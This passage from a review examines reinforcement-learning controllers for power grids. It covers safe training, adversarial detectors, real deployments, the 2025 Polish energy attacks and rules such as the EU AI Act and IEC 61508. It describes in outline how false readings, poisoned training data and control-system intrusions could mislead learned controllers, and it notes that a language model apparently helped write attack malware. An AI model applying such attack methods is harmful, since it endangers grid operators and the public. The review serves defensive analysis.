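The method also changes how training combines reward and safety. Each round of training produces one direction for changing the policy's weights to increase reward and another to reduce risk, and the two may conflict. Suppose the policy has two weights, the reward direction is $(1,0)$ and the safety direction is $(-1,1)$. Their sum, $(0,1)$, reduces risk but gains no reward. Before combining them, the method removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. A small enough step along any positive mixture of these two increases reward and reduces risk.

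Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises the reward and lowers the average risk score if the directions are exact and the step is small enough. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the finished policy stays within its limits.

The method was tested on emergency braking and four simulated robot tasks. The braking policy stopped safely from all 15 starting points, at a cost 1.05 per cent above the optimum, whereas Lagrangian PPO failed from at least one. In the robot tasks, the method's violation rates were between 0.3 and 4.9 per cent, compared with 3.3 to 48.5 per cent for Lagrangian PPO. This safety reduced reward in the racing-car task, where a rival method with far more violations earned nearly twice as much.

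These results make the method a good candidate for the RL2Grid tasks, where Lagrangian PPO did badly. But Hao and colleagues did not test the method on a power grid or with false readings.

### Detectors trained against a learned attacker

A detector can respond to false data directly, but it may only recognise the attacks it was trained on. In *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) trained a detector and an attacker against each other on a reduced 10-bus version of the 39-bus grid. The attacker altered the droop setting of one inverter at a time, usually reversing it so that the inverter amplified frequency swings. The attack targets commands and settings rather than sensor readings, though the detector's job is similar.

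A neural network predicted the grid's state from recent measurements. The detector had to use the prediction error to identify which bus was under attack, or determine that none was. The attacker received a reward for disturbing the grid's frequency and a penalty whenever the detector detected the attack.

Over five training runs, the detector was right 63 to 77 per cent of the time. A conventional detector, trained beforehand on randomly generated attacks, was right 36 to 61 per cent of the time against the same attackers. But the conventional detector was better at recognising simple, constant attacks on most buses, because the learned attacker had mostly targeted one bus and the detector trained against it had seen few attacks on the others.

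Chen and colleagues therefore trained the conventional detector further against a new attacker. The retrained detector performed about as well as the original, or better, on constant attacks. Its accuracy against the new attacker was only 33 to 46 per cent, compared with 12 to 33 per cent for the conventional detector. Random guessing among the 11 possible answers would score about 9 per cent.

The lower accuracy is partly a sign that the detector worked, because the new attacker used weaker attacks to avoid detection and the extra frequency disturbance fell by about half. A detector can therefore reduce harm even when it misses most attacks, if the attacker has a reason to avoid being caught. The published accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show how often the detector would interrupt normal operation.

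### What a false alarm costs

In *Cyberattack Aware Load Frequency Control in Power Systems*, Fahim, Atat and colleagues combined a learned frequency controller with a detector. They tested the detector on a 486-bus model of the Iberian grid and reported false alarms separately. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the readings don't follow the usual pattern. When the detector raises an alarm, the controller switches from measured demand to a forecast.

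The headline detection rate of more than 92 per cent applies when the attacker falsifies 5 per cent of the data. For attacks on the grid's most vulnerable buses, the average was 92.3 per cent, with false alarms on 14.3 per cent of clean samples. With 10 per cent of the data falsified, detection fell to 90.9 per cent and false alarms rose to 16.2 per cent. The hardest attacks to detect raised some readings and lowered others. In the worst case, the detector caught 88.5 per cent of them and gave false alarms on 23.5 per cent of clean samples.

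These rates look very different once attacks are rare. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is false. Out of 100,000 samples, 100 are then false and 99,900 are clean, and the better of the two averages gives

$$100\times0.923\approx 92\ \text{real alarms},\qquad 99{,}900\times0.143\approx 14{,}300\ \text{false alarms}.$$

Only about one alarm in 155 signals a real attack. A detector that checked the readings every five minutes would raise about 41 false alarms on a day with no attack.

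If each alarm hands control to a fallback controller, a false alarm forfeits whatever the learned controller would have gained over the fallback in that time. Here the operator would lose about 14 per cent of the learned controller's benefit, and switching back and forth might also disturb the system. The handover is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents in one attacked sample is more than about 155 times the learned controller's normal gain per sample. Preventing a blackout could easily meet that condition, but protecting the savings from one home battery probably would not.

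If errors on successive samples were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to 0.3 per cent and detection to 79 per cent, and about one confirmed alarm in five would be real. In practice, false alarms are likely to cluster, because an unusual day may look suspicious for hours. A frequency controller may also not have time to wait. An attacker might set off alarms on purpose if the fallback is easier to exploit.

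Fahim and colleagues provide little evidence on how their whole system performs. They compare it with a conventional controller in a single graph of one attack, lasting about 35 seconds. Their controller switched to the forecast, while the conventional one had no detector and followed the false data. The conventional controller might have done as well if it had been given the same alarm and forecast. They do not report how the frequency behaves after a false alarm, when a less accurate forecast replaces a correct measurement.

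### How the defences compare

The table also includes adversarial training and extra sensors, whose results appear in earlier sections.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step shield | Actions predicted to break a limit on the next step | A grid model, true readings and a safe alternative | Vetoes on about 15% of steps after an outage, with some lines still overloaded |
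| Shield with planning and an error margin | Dead ends, and false readings within the margin | The same, plus a trustworthy bound on the error | Unused capacity, such as one eighth of solar output in the feeder example |
| Constrained training | Frequent violations in familiar conditions | A simulator and a cost for each violation | Poor control where feedback is rare, and no margin under attack |
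| Adversarial training | Attacks similar to those used in training | A simulator and a strong simulated attacker | From nothing to more than half of the normal reward |
| Detector with a fallback | Attacks that make the data look abnormal | Examples of attacks, and a fallback that doesn't use the suspect data | False alarms on 10 to 16% of clean samples, on average |
| Extra or protected sensors | False data from a limited number of meters | Meters that the attacker can't reach | Equipment, and computation that grows quickly with the number of meters |

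Nobody has tested these defences on the same grid against the same attack, so the entries in the last column can't be ranked against one another. The defences can also affect each other. Constrained training tends to produce a policy that operates right at its limit, so a shield with an error margin would often override it. To avoid this, the policy would need training with that margin in place.

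A detector and a shield might work better together. An alarm could temporarily widen the shield's error margin instead of handing over control. A false alarm would then leave a little capacity unused for a few minutes, and the learned controller would keep running. The shield would still have to find a safe action with the wider margin, which was not always possible in the earlier solar plant example without reducing the plant's output.

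## Learned controllers in real plants and recorded attacks on energy systems

Nearly all the attacks and defences described so far were run in simulation. Learned controllers have run real equipment, mainly in cooling plants, a gas-processing plant and a few power stations. One was also tried in a Chinese grid control room, but it appears not to have controlled the grid. Attackers have disrupted energy systems several times, but none of the attacks described below hit a learned controller. There is therefore no direct evidence of how such a controller fares against a real attacker, and any estimate has to come from comparing the deployments with the attacks.

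### Cooling systems

The best-documented deployment of a learned controller is in air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests by Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane on two chiller plants, which make cold water for cooling buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps in use. A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run, because switching a chiller has effects that last for hours and the learned part looked only 15 minutes ahead.

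The policy's software discarded any action that broke one of 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predicted how each remaining action would affect energy use and 24 measured quantities that also had limits. The software removed actions that might break a limit, using a wider margin when the networks disagreed. The building's own management system checked the chosen action and could change it. If the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, the conventional rule-based controller took over automatically. Staff at either company could also switch the policy off, but only Trane could switch it back on.

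The policy had full control within limits, since the plant carried out its settings whenever the switch was on. The policy and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The policy's developers report that it used 9 per cent less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, although engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts these as two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

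In the building tests, the policy kept within the 24 measured limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did, and the building managers accepted some violations. These results contradict the reasoning of Su and colleagues, who treat every deployed method as safe reinforcement learning because a method in service must avoid breaking its limits. A cooling system can tolerate water that is briefly too warm, but many limits on a power grid cannot be broken even briefly.

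The policy also learned on the real plant, because no accurate simulator was available. It retrained every day and used about 14 decisions a day, or 5 per cent of the total, to try promising actions with uncertain effects. A grid operator would find it hard to accept that many daily experiments on a transmission network.

Even without an attacker, many of the readings were wrong. Luo and colleagues found missing data, stuck sensors, sudden jumps and physically impossible values. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but engineers discovered others only by watching the policy closely or after the plant rejected it. At one point, a chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, so the policy learned to set that chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water.

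This correction is useful as long as the supply sensor is accurate. If an attacker shifted the supply reading by a small, constant amount, a policy that retrains every day might adapt to the false value in the same way. The filter that removes risky actions uses the same sensors as the policy, so it has the same weakness as the shields discussed earlier. Luo and colleagues did not test an attack.

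Google used a related system in its data centres first. Su and colleagues describe a controller that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and picks the settings it predicts will use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system then verifies the settings and applies them. Su and colleagues do not say how long the controller ran. Rawat does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to the data-centre one, so the data centres probably used the same kind of method.

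### A voltage policy in a grid control room

A trial in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, came closer to grid operation. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype installed in the provincial grid company's control centre in November 2019. The company funded the work, and some of its staff were co-authors. Every five minutes the policy read the voltages and power flows around the city of Zhangjiagang, an area with 45 substations and about 100 lines. It then chose voltage setpoints for 12 generators in five power plants to reduce losses while keeping voltages and line flows within limits.

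Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid in six weeks. The policy found valid settings for 99.41 per cent of them, which leaves about 43 failures, or about one a day. In the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, its settings fully corrected the violation in 1,014 and reduced it in the other five. Losses fell by an average of 3.6 per cent.

These figures appear to be calculated from real data, not measured on a grid under the policy's control. Diao and colleagues describe the results as numerical simulations in a real-time environment. They also mention a separate pilot, still under way at the time, that would let a policy switch capacitors and reactors directly in a small zone. The prototype therefore seems to work more as an advisory tool than as a controller. Diao and colleagues do not say whether operators followed its settings, and they describe no interlocks or fallback.

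Diao and colleagues also duplicated the snapshots and shuffled the copies before setting aside a fifth for testing, so the test data were not fully independent of the training data. If the split was random, at least 80 per cent of the test snapshots also had a copy in the training data. A good score on such a test does not show how the policy would handle unfamiliar conditions.

Four years later, one of the Jiangsu developers worked with engineers at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still called practical deployment "nascent" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. They used a model of the operator's grid, simplified from about 21,000 buses to 1,200. They trained a voltage policy on 20 chosen outages and ran 5,000 tests on ten others. The policy corrected the voltage in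 a single step in every test.

Shi and colleagues deliberately trained policies for a 200-bus grid with line impedances that were wrong by up to 20 per cent. The policies still corrected voltages on the accurate model, though some caused higher losses. This suggests that moderate errors in a simulator need not ruin a voltage policy. Little can be inferred about attacks, because the errors affected only training and the policies received accurate measurements in the tests.

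### Gas treatment, power stations and hardware tests

The automation firm Yokogawa installed several coordinated learned policies for the oil company Aramco at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to a company announcement in Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The policies directly control acid gas removal, in which a solvent called amine strips corrosive gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas.

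Yokogawa trained the policies in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. In early results from an evaluation still in progress, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and operators had to intervene much less often. The announcement does not state how long the policies had run, how far they could move each setting or what would take over if they failed. Operators who rarely intervene may get less practice at taking over.

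Su and colleagues list four more deployments.

| Site | What the controller adjusts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Four gas turbines in Dubai | Turbine tuning, based on inlet temperature | Potential for lower emissions and less seasonal tuning |
| Four large coal-fired plants in China | About 100 combustion settings | Combustion efficiency up by at most 0.52% in tests of 1 to 1.5 hours |
| Small data centres of the Canadian company TELUS | Cooling | Nearly 12% less electricity a year in pilot tests |
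| A commercial building in northern Europe | Heating, ventilation and cooling | 54% lower spending on these services |

The coal-plant and TELUS controllers use model-based rather than model-free learning. The coal-plant gain is measured against efficiency at the start of each test, so part of it could have other causes. The review does not describe a fallback for any of the four controllers.

Su and colleagues conclude that learned controllers have so far been used on a small scale and where the risk is low. They consider these controllers unsuitable for protection relays, which must respond within milliseconds to every type of fault, and for core grid dispatch, where conventional optimisation gives stronger assurances. The deployments are consistent with this advice, since most save energy or fuel in a single plant, where a conventional controller could do the same job at a higher cost.

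Some laboratories connect a controller to real equipment and simulate only the grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes such a test, in which an AI voltage controller was connected to commercial inverters and battery hardware. The controller may or may not use reinforcement learning. One of the researchers told Sandia Lab News that simulations tend to miss communication problems that arise when software exchanges data with real devices. Lost communication was also the main effect of the largest part of the Polish attacks.

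### Earlier attacks on industrial and power systems

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known real case of false readings hiding physical damage. It attacked a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, making centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while replaying earlier, normal readings to the operators.

In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, which mistakenly calls this attack Stuxnet, reports that it affected 250,000 people. A year later, malware sent commands directly to breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut power again. In both cases the attackers could command the breakers to open, so they didn't need to deceive a controller.

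### The Polish attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national incident response teams, attributes all the attacks to the same group and describes their purpose as purely destructive.

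Each farm connects to the grid through an unmanned substation that the distribution operator monitors and controls remotely. The attackers entered through remote-access equipment that was reachable from the internet and protected only by a password. Many devices inside still had their factory passwords. The attackers disabled the remote terminal units, which send readings to the operator and receive its commands, by corrupting their software or deleting their files. In two cases they also disabled protection relays. They changed the passwords on other communication devices and gave them unreachable addresses, apparently to slow repairs.

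The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too, but losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

The heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were inside its network between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people. They stole passwords and searched for industrial control systems. On 29 December they launched a wiper, a program that destroys data. Security software stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt that day also failed.

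The attackers' identity is not settled. CERT Polska found that their servers and routers largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* links that group to Russia's security service, the FSB, and notes that the security firms Dragos and ESET suspect Sandworm, a group in Russian military intelligence.

### The second heat and power plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska published details of an attack on a second heat and power plant, carried out on the same day as the first. Poland's prime minister had already said in January that two such plants were hit (The Hacker News, 2026). The second plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and the attackers did stop physical equipment there.

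CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route. They started at one of the wind farms and crossed a private cellular network that the distribution operator uses to reach remote equipment. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other, and a controller at the plant still had its factory password. CERT Polska believes nobody had seen this route in a real attack before, but it found that the configuration error is common in Poland and thinks it is widespread elsewhere.

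| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The attackers begin scanning the cellular network |
| 21 December | They scan the plant's internal network |
| 25 December | They connect to three industrial controllers, probably to prepare the attack |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | Activity on the day of the attack begins |
| About 7:00 | The attack on the control systems shuts down a steam turbine and the water treatment system |
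| About 7:30 | Staff begin recovery while the attackers are still in the network |
| About 10:10 | The attackers' activity in the plant ends |

According to plant staff, the attackers stopped the controllers and locked them with a password. Staff reset the controllers to their factory state and reloaded the control programs from backups. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The reset shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and the attackers had already destroyed the data on the device they had used to get in.

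The plant's staff did not at first recognise the attack. A contractor was doing maintenance at the time, so they assumed its engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

### How recorded attacks differ from laboratory ones

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland took over devices, disabled them or destroyed data. By contrast, many laboratory attacks change a controller's readings by 5 or 10 per cent and leave everything else working. Stuxnet had elements of both, since it manipulated the equipment and hid the effects behind false readings. However, those readings were meant to deceive people, and they replaced the true values entirely. None of the line-switching experiments described earlier tested this combination of physical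 harm and false data.

Disabling a device requires much less knowledge than misleading a controller with plausible readings. At the second Polish plant, the attackers failed to connect to some motor drives, and CERT Polska thinks incomplete reconnaissance was the likely reason. An attacker who lacked such basic information could hardly have calculated false readings that agree with one another across a grid.

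But the attackers had the access needed for subtler attacks. The remote terminal units they destroyed carry the readings that a grid controller would use, and an attacker who can replace such a unit's software might be able to make it report false values instead. At the larger plant, intruders also had months to study the control systems. The attackers' choice of methods in Poland therefore depended on their aims and their knowledge of the process at least as much as on their access.

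The lack of a known attack on a learned controller is weak evidence of safety, because so few of these controllers exist. If 20 of them had each run for two years without an attack, the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly rate of attacks would be about 3 divided by the 40 controller-years, or 7.5 per cent, by a standard statistical rule. This limit also assumes that someone noticed and reported every attack. At the second Polish plant, a stopped turbine was at first blamed on a contractor's mistake. A learned controller that performs slightly worse because of false readings would be much easier to mistake for a badly tuned one, especially in a plant where sensors often drift or stick.

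A simple, destructive attack could also disable a learned controller. If a central policy had been coordinating the 30 Polish farms, it would have lost its readings and its ability to send commands. The farms kept running without contact with the operator, and any learned controller for such sites would need local controls that can keep them running when contact is lost. Filling gaps with recent readings, as the building controller did, helps only with short interruptions.

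A fallback controller is as exposed as the learned policy if it runs on the equipment under attack. In Google's building tests, the conventional fallback controller was part of the building management system. An attacker who stopped and locked that system, as the attackers did with the controllers in Poland, would have disabled both the fallback and the policy's means of controlling the equipment. A relay that measures voltage itself and has no network connection would keep working. The Polish attackers disabled relays in two cases, so a relay that attackers can reach over the network does not provide the same protection.

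Policies that keep learning in service are also vulnerable to long intrusions, which give attackers time to corrupt the training data. The attackers were active in the second plant's network for about 11 days. A controller like the one in the building tests collects some 300 samples a day, so intruders with access to its data could have altered about 3,300 of them, or roughly a third of a month's training data. The Jiangsu developers also updated their policy twice a week from control-centre data. To restore such a controller after an attack, operators would need a copy of the policy from before the intrusion and training data known to be clean. Reloading the latest backup got the Polish plant running again, but with a learning controller it could bring back a corrupted policy.

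In the recorded attacks, AI has so far appeared as a tool for attackers. CERT Polska thinks that a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the Polish manufacturer. The code contained nonsensical comments, and it overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, although overwriting the whole file would have been faster. The attackers had entered the company through a network device whose stolen configuration was already public, including on a forum used by criminals.

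Better tools could make precise attacks easier by helping intruders work out how a plant behaves and which readings matter. They could equally lead to more frequent simple, destructive attacks, which already stop turbines and cut communications. The Polish attacks relied on default passwords and poorly separated networks, so fixing those would hinder both kinds of attack, whether or not the target uses a learned controller.

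## What laws, standards and expert reviews ask for before deployment

Most rules that apply to a learned grid controller were written for AI or industrial equipment in general. The European Union's AI Act will cover some of these controllers from December 2027. Functional-safety standards make it hard to use learned controllers in protective systems, and US guidance is mostly voluntary. None of these rules specifies how much false data a controller must withstand.

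### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the term. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the organisation using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law for the system to count as high-risk. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small private microgrid.

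The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components that are intended to reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

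It is unclear, for example, whether a voltage controller sold to reduce energy losses counts. Its purpose is optimisation, but an overvoltage can damage equipment. The answer may depend on whether relays and other safeguards would remove the danger if the controller failed.

The draft examples for electricity do not settle the question:

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
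| Guarding the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | Yes |
| Warning the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No |
| Monitoring grid networks for cyberattacks | No |

The European Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the forecast and harm. None of the AI systems in its electricity examples acts on the grid by itself. The closest comparison is road traffic, where AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk and AI that only analyses traffic is not. By that logic, a reinforcement learning policy that switches lines itself would be high-risk, but one that advises a dispatcher might not be. Tjhay and colleagues, however, describe that advisory task as high-risk.

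The draft EU guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The Commission's consultation closed in June 2026, and a final version should follow before the rules take effect.

The 2026 amendment moved that date for electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Controllers already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if its provider described the changes in advance. A policy could therefore remain legally approved after retraining, even though retraining invalidates any formal proof about its weights.

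### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests doing this with backups and fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning, providers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later inputs.

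As Tjhay and colleagues quote it, Article 15 requires providers to have measures against two kinds of attack described earlier: manipulated training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A physical disturbance attack fits this wording less well because it leaves the controller's readings accurate.

The article does not define an acceptable failure rate or how strong an attacker to test against. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they were late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules. A provider could comply with the article by testing only against random errors, which did far less damage than a learned attacker in the line-switching experiments.

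The amendment also allows a system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The provider must still show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. For a grid controller, that evidence should include how the controller responds to false readings from meters that the provider neither makes nor controls.

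### Stability and reachability in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on assessing neural networks with formal methods, offers more precise definitions. Stability means that a network's output stays the same, or nearly so, when its input changes within a given range. For a policy that picks one action from a list, this becomes

$$\pi(\hat{s})=\pi(s)\quad\text{for every }\hat{s}\in B(s),$$

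where $B(s)$ is the set of readings an attacker could substitute for the true state $s$. Reachability concerns a network that acts repeatedly on its surroundings. It asks whether the system can get from a given set of starting states to a given set of later ones, such as a blackout.

Stability is a better test for image recognition than for control. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a little noise is added, so the label should not change. On a grid, a small real change in a line's load can require a different action. A policy that never does anything is perfectly stable, but it would let an overloaded line trip. A policy can also fail the stability test without doing much harm. For example, an attack changed nearly all of the home-battery policy's actions, but most of them only slightly.

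Reachability is closer to what a grid operator needs to know, but proving it requires a model of the grid and a calculation that few tools can complete. Tjhay and colleagues instead measured how many steps their controller survived under simulated attack, which gives useful test results but not a proof. They also note that the standard applies mainly to classification and regression and provides no performance metrics for these properties.

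### Functional safety and learned controllers

Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, engineers first identify a hazard and then define a safety function that prevents it, such as a relay that disconnects a plant when the voltage is too high. They assign the function one of four safety integrity levels according to how much it must reduce the risk. For functions that operate often or continuously, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The last column is calculated with the statistical rule used earlier for attack rates, at 95 per cent confidence.

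| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Engineers can split the testing across many identical devices, but testing still cannot show that a system meets the higher levels. They therefore rely on known failure rates for hardware and on a strict development process for software, in which they trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. The 2010 edition of the standard also recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

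ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by its role and by how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology. Some AI can meet those standards directly, some needs extra evidence, and for some no adequate method yet exists. The report also covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it, for example by causing dangerous situations more often.

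The usual solution is to keep the policy outside the safety function, which can then be simple enough to analyse. The policy saves energy or money, while a relay or a conventional controller enforces the limits. Yokogawa's gas plant and Google's cooling tests both used this kind of arrangement.

The policy still affects how reliable the safety function has to be. IEC 61508 has a less strict scale for functions that operate no more than once a year. At level 1, such a function may fail up to one time in ten. After a line outage, Malik's shield rejected almost two actions an hour, so it would have to meet the hourly limits in the table.

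Protection can't always be kept separate from the learned policy. A learned policy for emergency load shedding, for example, is itself a protective function. Separation is also difficult for line switching, because a relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects the equipment but not the customers' supply.

IEC 61508 also mostly leaves attacks to security standards. Its failure rates describe random faults, but an attacker can disable the relay just when the policy is reading false data.

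### Guidance and oversight in the United States

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, check that a proposed use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes.

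Some of this advice is easier to follow for forecasting than for control. The agencies favour sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it, but a closed-loop controller needs a way to send commands back in. People also can't approve each action of a fast frequency controller. They can supervise it only by setting its limits in advance and being able to switch it off.

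NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, but its white papers are not enforceable. Its mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover matters such as access to control systems and changes to their software, whether or not the systems use AI. These standards apply to the high-voltage grid but not to most distribution feeders, where researchers have studied learned voltage control most. In a column for the trade publication RTO Insider, Knuckey argues that the industry urgently needs to define "reliable AI" before deploying it.

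On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI. It gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI systems and disclose their policies for managing them. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls the inquiry an audit in its headline. The commission will compare the policies with common AI governance frameworks.

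The order defines AI broadly enough to include a learned controller. Utility Dive reports more modest uses, such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation. Public sources do not currently show whether any New York utility lets a learned policy control equipment. The inventories could show this, but not how such a policy behaves under attack.

### RAND's simulations and a critical review

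Guidance for individual operators may miss problems that arise when many of them adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied this with a game-theory model in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). In the model, some players generate power, others buy it for groups of customers, and all of them lose heavily if supply and demand do not match.

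At each turn, the model selects one player at random, who picks action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{Tu(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Tu(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff and a larger $T$ means fewer mistakes. If there are two actions and the better one leads by 5 on the scale of $Tu$, the player still picks the worse one about 7 times in 1,000.

Tapia and colleagues gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 turns. Players without AI could choose only actions close to their current one, while players with AI could choose from the full range. As AI spread, more runs fell from the best outcome to a much worse one. A player with the full range of actions could make a mistake too large for the next player to offset. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communications and better selection of the best action) caused no such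 decline.

In this model, though, "AI" only means a wider choice of actions. Nothing learns, and human players with the same choice would cause the same decline. The decline also appeared in the baseline runs, where every player had the full range of actions and none had AI. Runs that restricted every player were stable, but they ended more than 60 times as far below the best outcome as runs with only a few AI-enabled players.

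The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its baseline did not fully reproduce the earlier study it builds on. Its model does not include line overloads, cascading failures or deliberate attackers, so RAND's account for general readers overstates the work when it describes simulations of "a working power grid". The results are a reason to study how several controllers interact, but they are little evidence of how likely a real grid is to be harmed. RAND also recommends test environments for AI and mandatory reporting of its use. New York's inventory is a step towards such reporting.

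Xie's 2026 review gives more direct guidance on what evidence to collect. It finds that many studies still judge AI by its accuracy or cost savings without working out how its errors would affect voltage, frequency or recovery from a blackout. It calls for scenario-specific stress tests, tests of the controller and grid together, fallback procedures, and records that let investigators reconstruct decisions. It also calls for concrete rules for human oversight, covering when operators should intervene and how they should restore an earlier version of the AI.

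Xie also compares four general frameworks, including the AI Act and the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, and finds them poorly connected to power-engineering standards and to decisions that take milliseconds or minutes. The comparison leaves out IEC 61508, the standard with the most specific requirements for protective functions. The paper is a narrative review by one author, so the choice of studies depends on Xie's judgement.

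### A sample safety case for a voltage controller

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. In the solar plant from the section on shields, a learned policy sets the reactive power, a shield keeps the voltage at or below 1.05 times its rated value, and a relay disconnects the plant at 1.055 times. The main claim in this plant's safety case would be that the controller will not cause a lasting overvoltage or endanger the wider grid, even if an attacker falsifies the data it receives over the network.

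| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shield always has a safe action available | A proof based on how fast solar output can rise and reactive power can fall |
| The model of the feeder is accurate enough | Field measurements of how voltage responds to small changes, repeated whenever the feeder changes |
| Readings stay within the shield's error margin, even under attack | A separately wired voltmeter, security tests and known physical limits |
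| The relay works if the shield fails | Trip tests, hardware failure rates and proof that the relay has no network connection |
| Retraining the policy cannot alter the shield or relay | Separate hardware, access records and clean backups |
| The grid can cope if the plant disconnects | Simulations, including the loss of many similar plants at once |

None of these claims depends on the policy performing well. Its performance affects the savings, which the operator can measure separately.

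The claim about readings under attack is the hardest to support. Engineers can measure a voltmeter's accuracy, but passing a security test shows only that the testers did not get through. If false readings exceed the shield's error margin, as in the earlier example, the voltage can rise far enough for the relay to disconnect the plant. This protects the feeder but loses the plant's power. If the same attack works on hundreds of plants, the last claim in the table may also fail.

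The operator could avoid relying on the readings by always assuming the plant's maximum output, as described earlier. But the policy could then use only 6 per cent of the plant's reactive range, so there would be little reason to install it.
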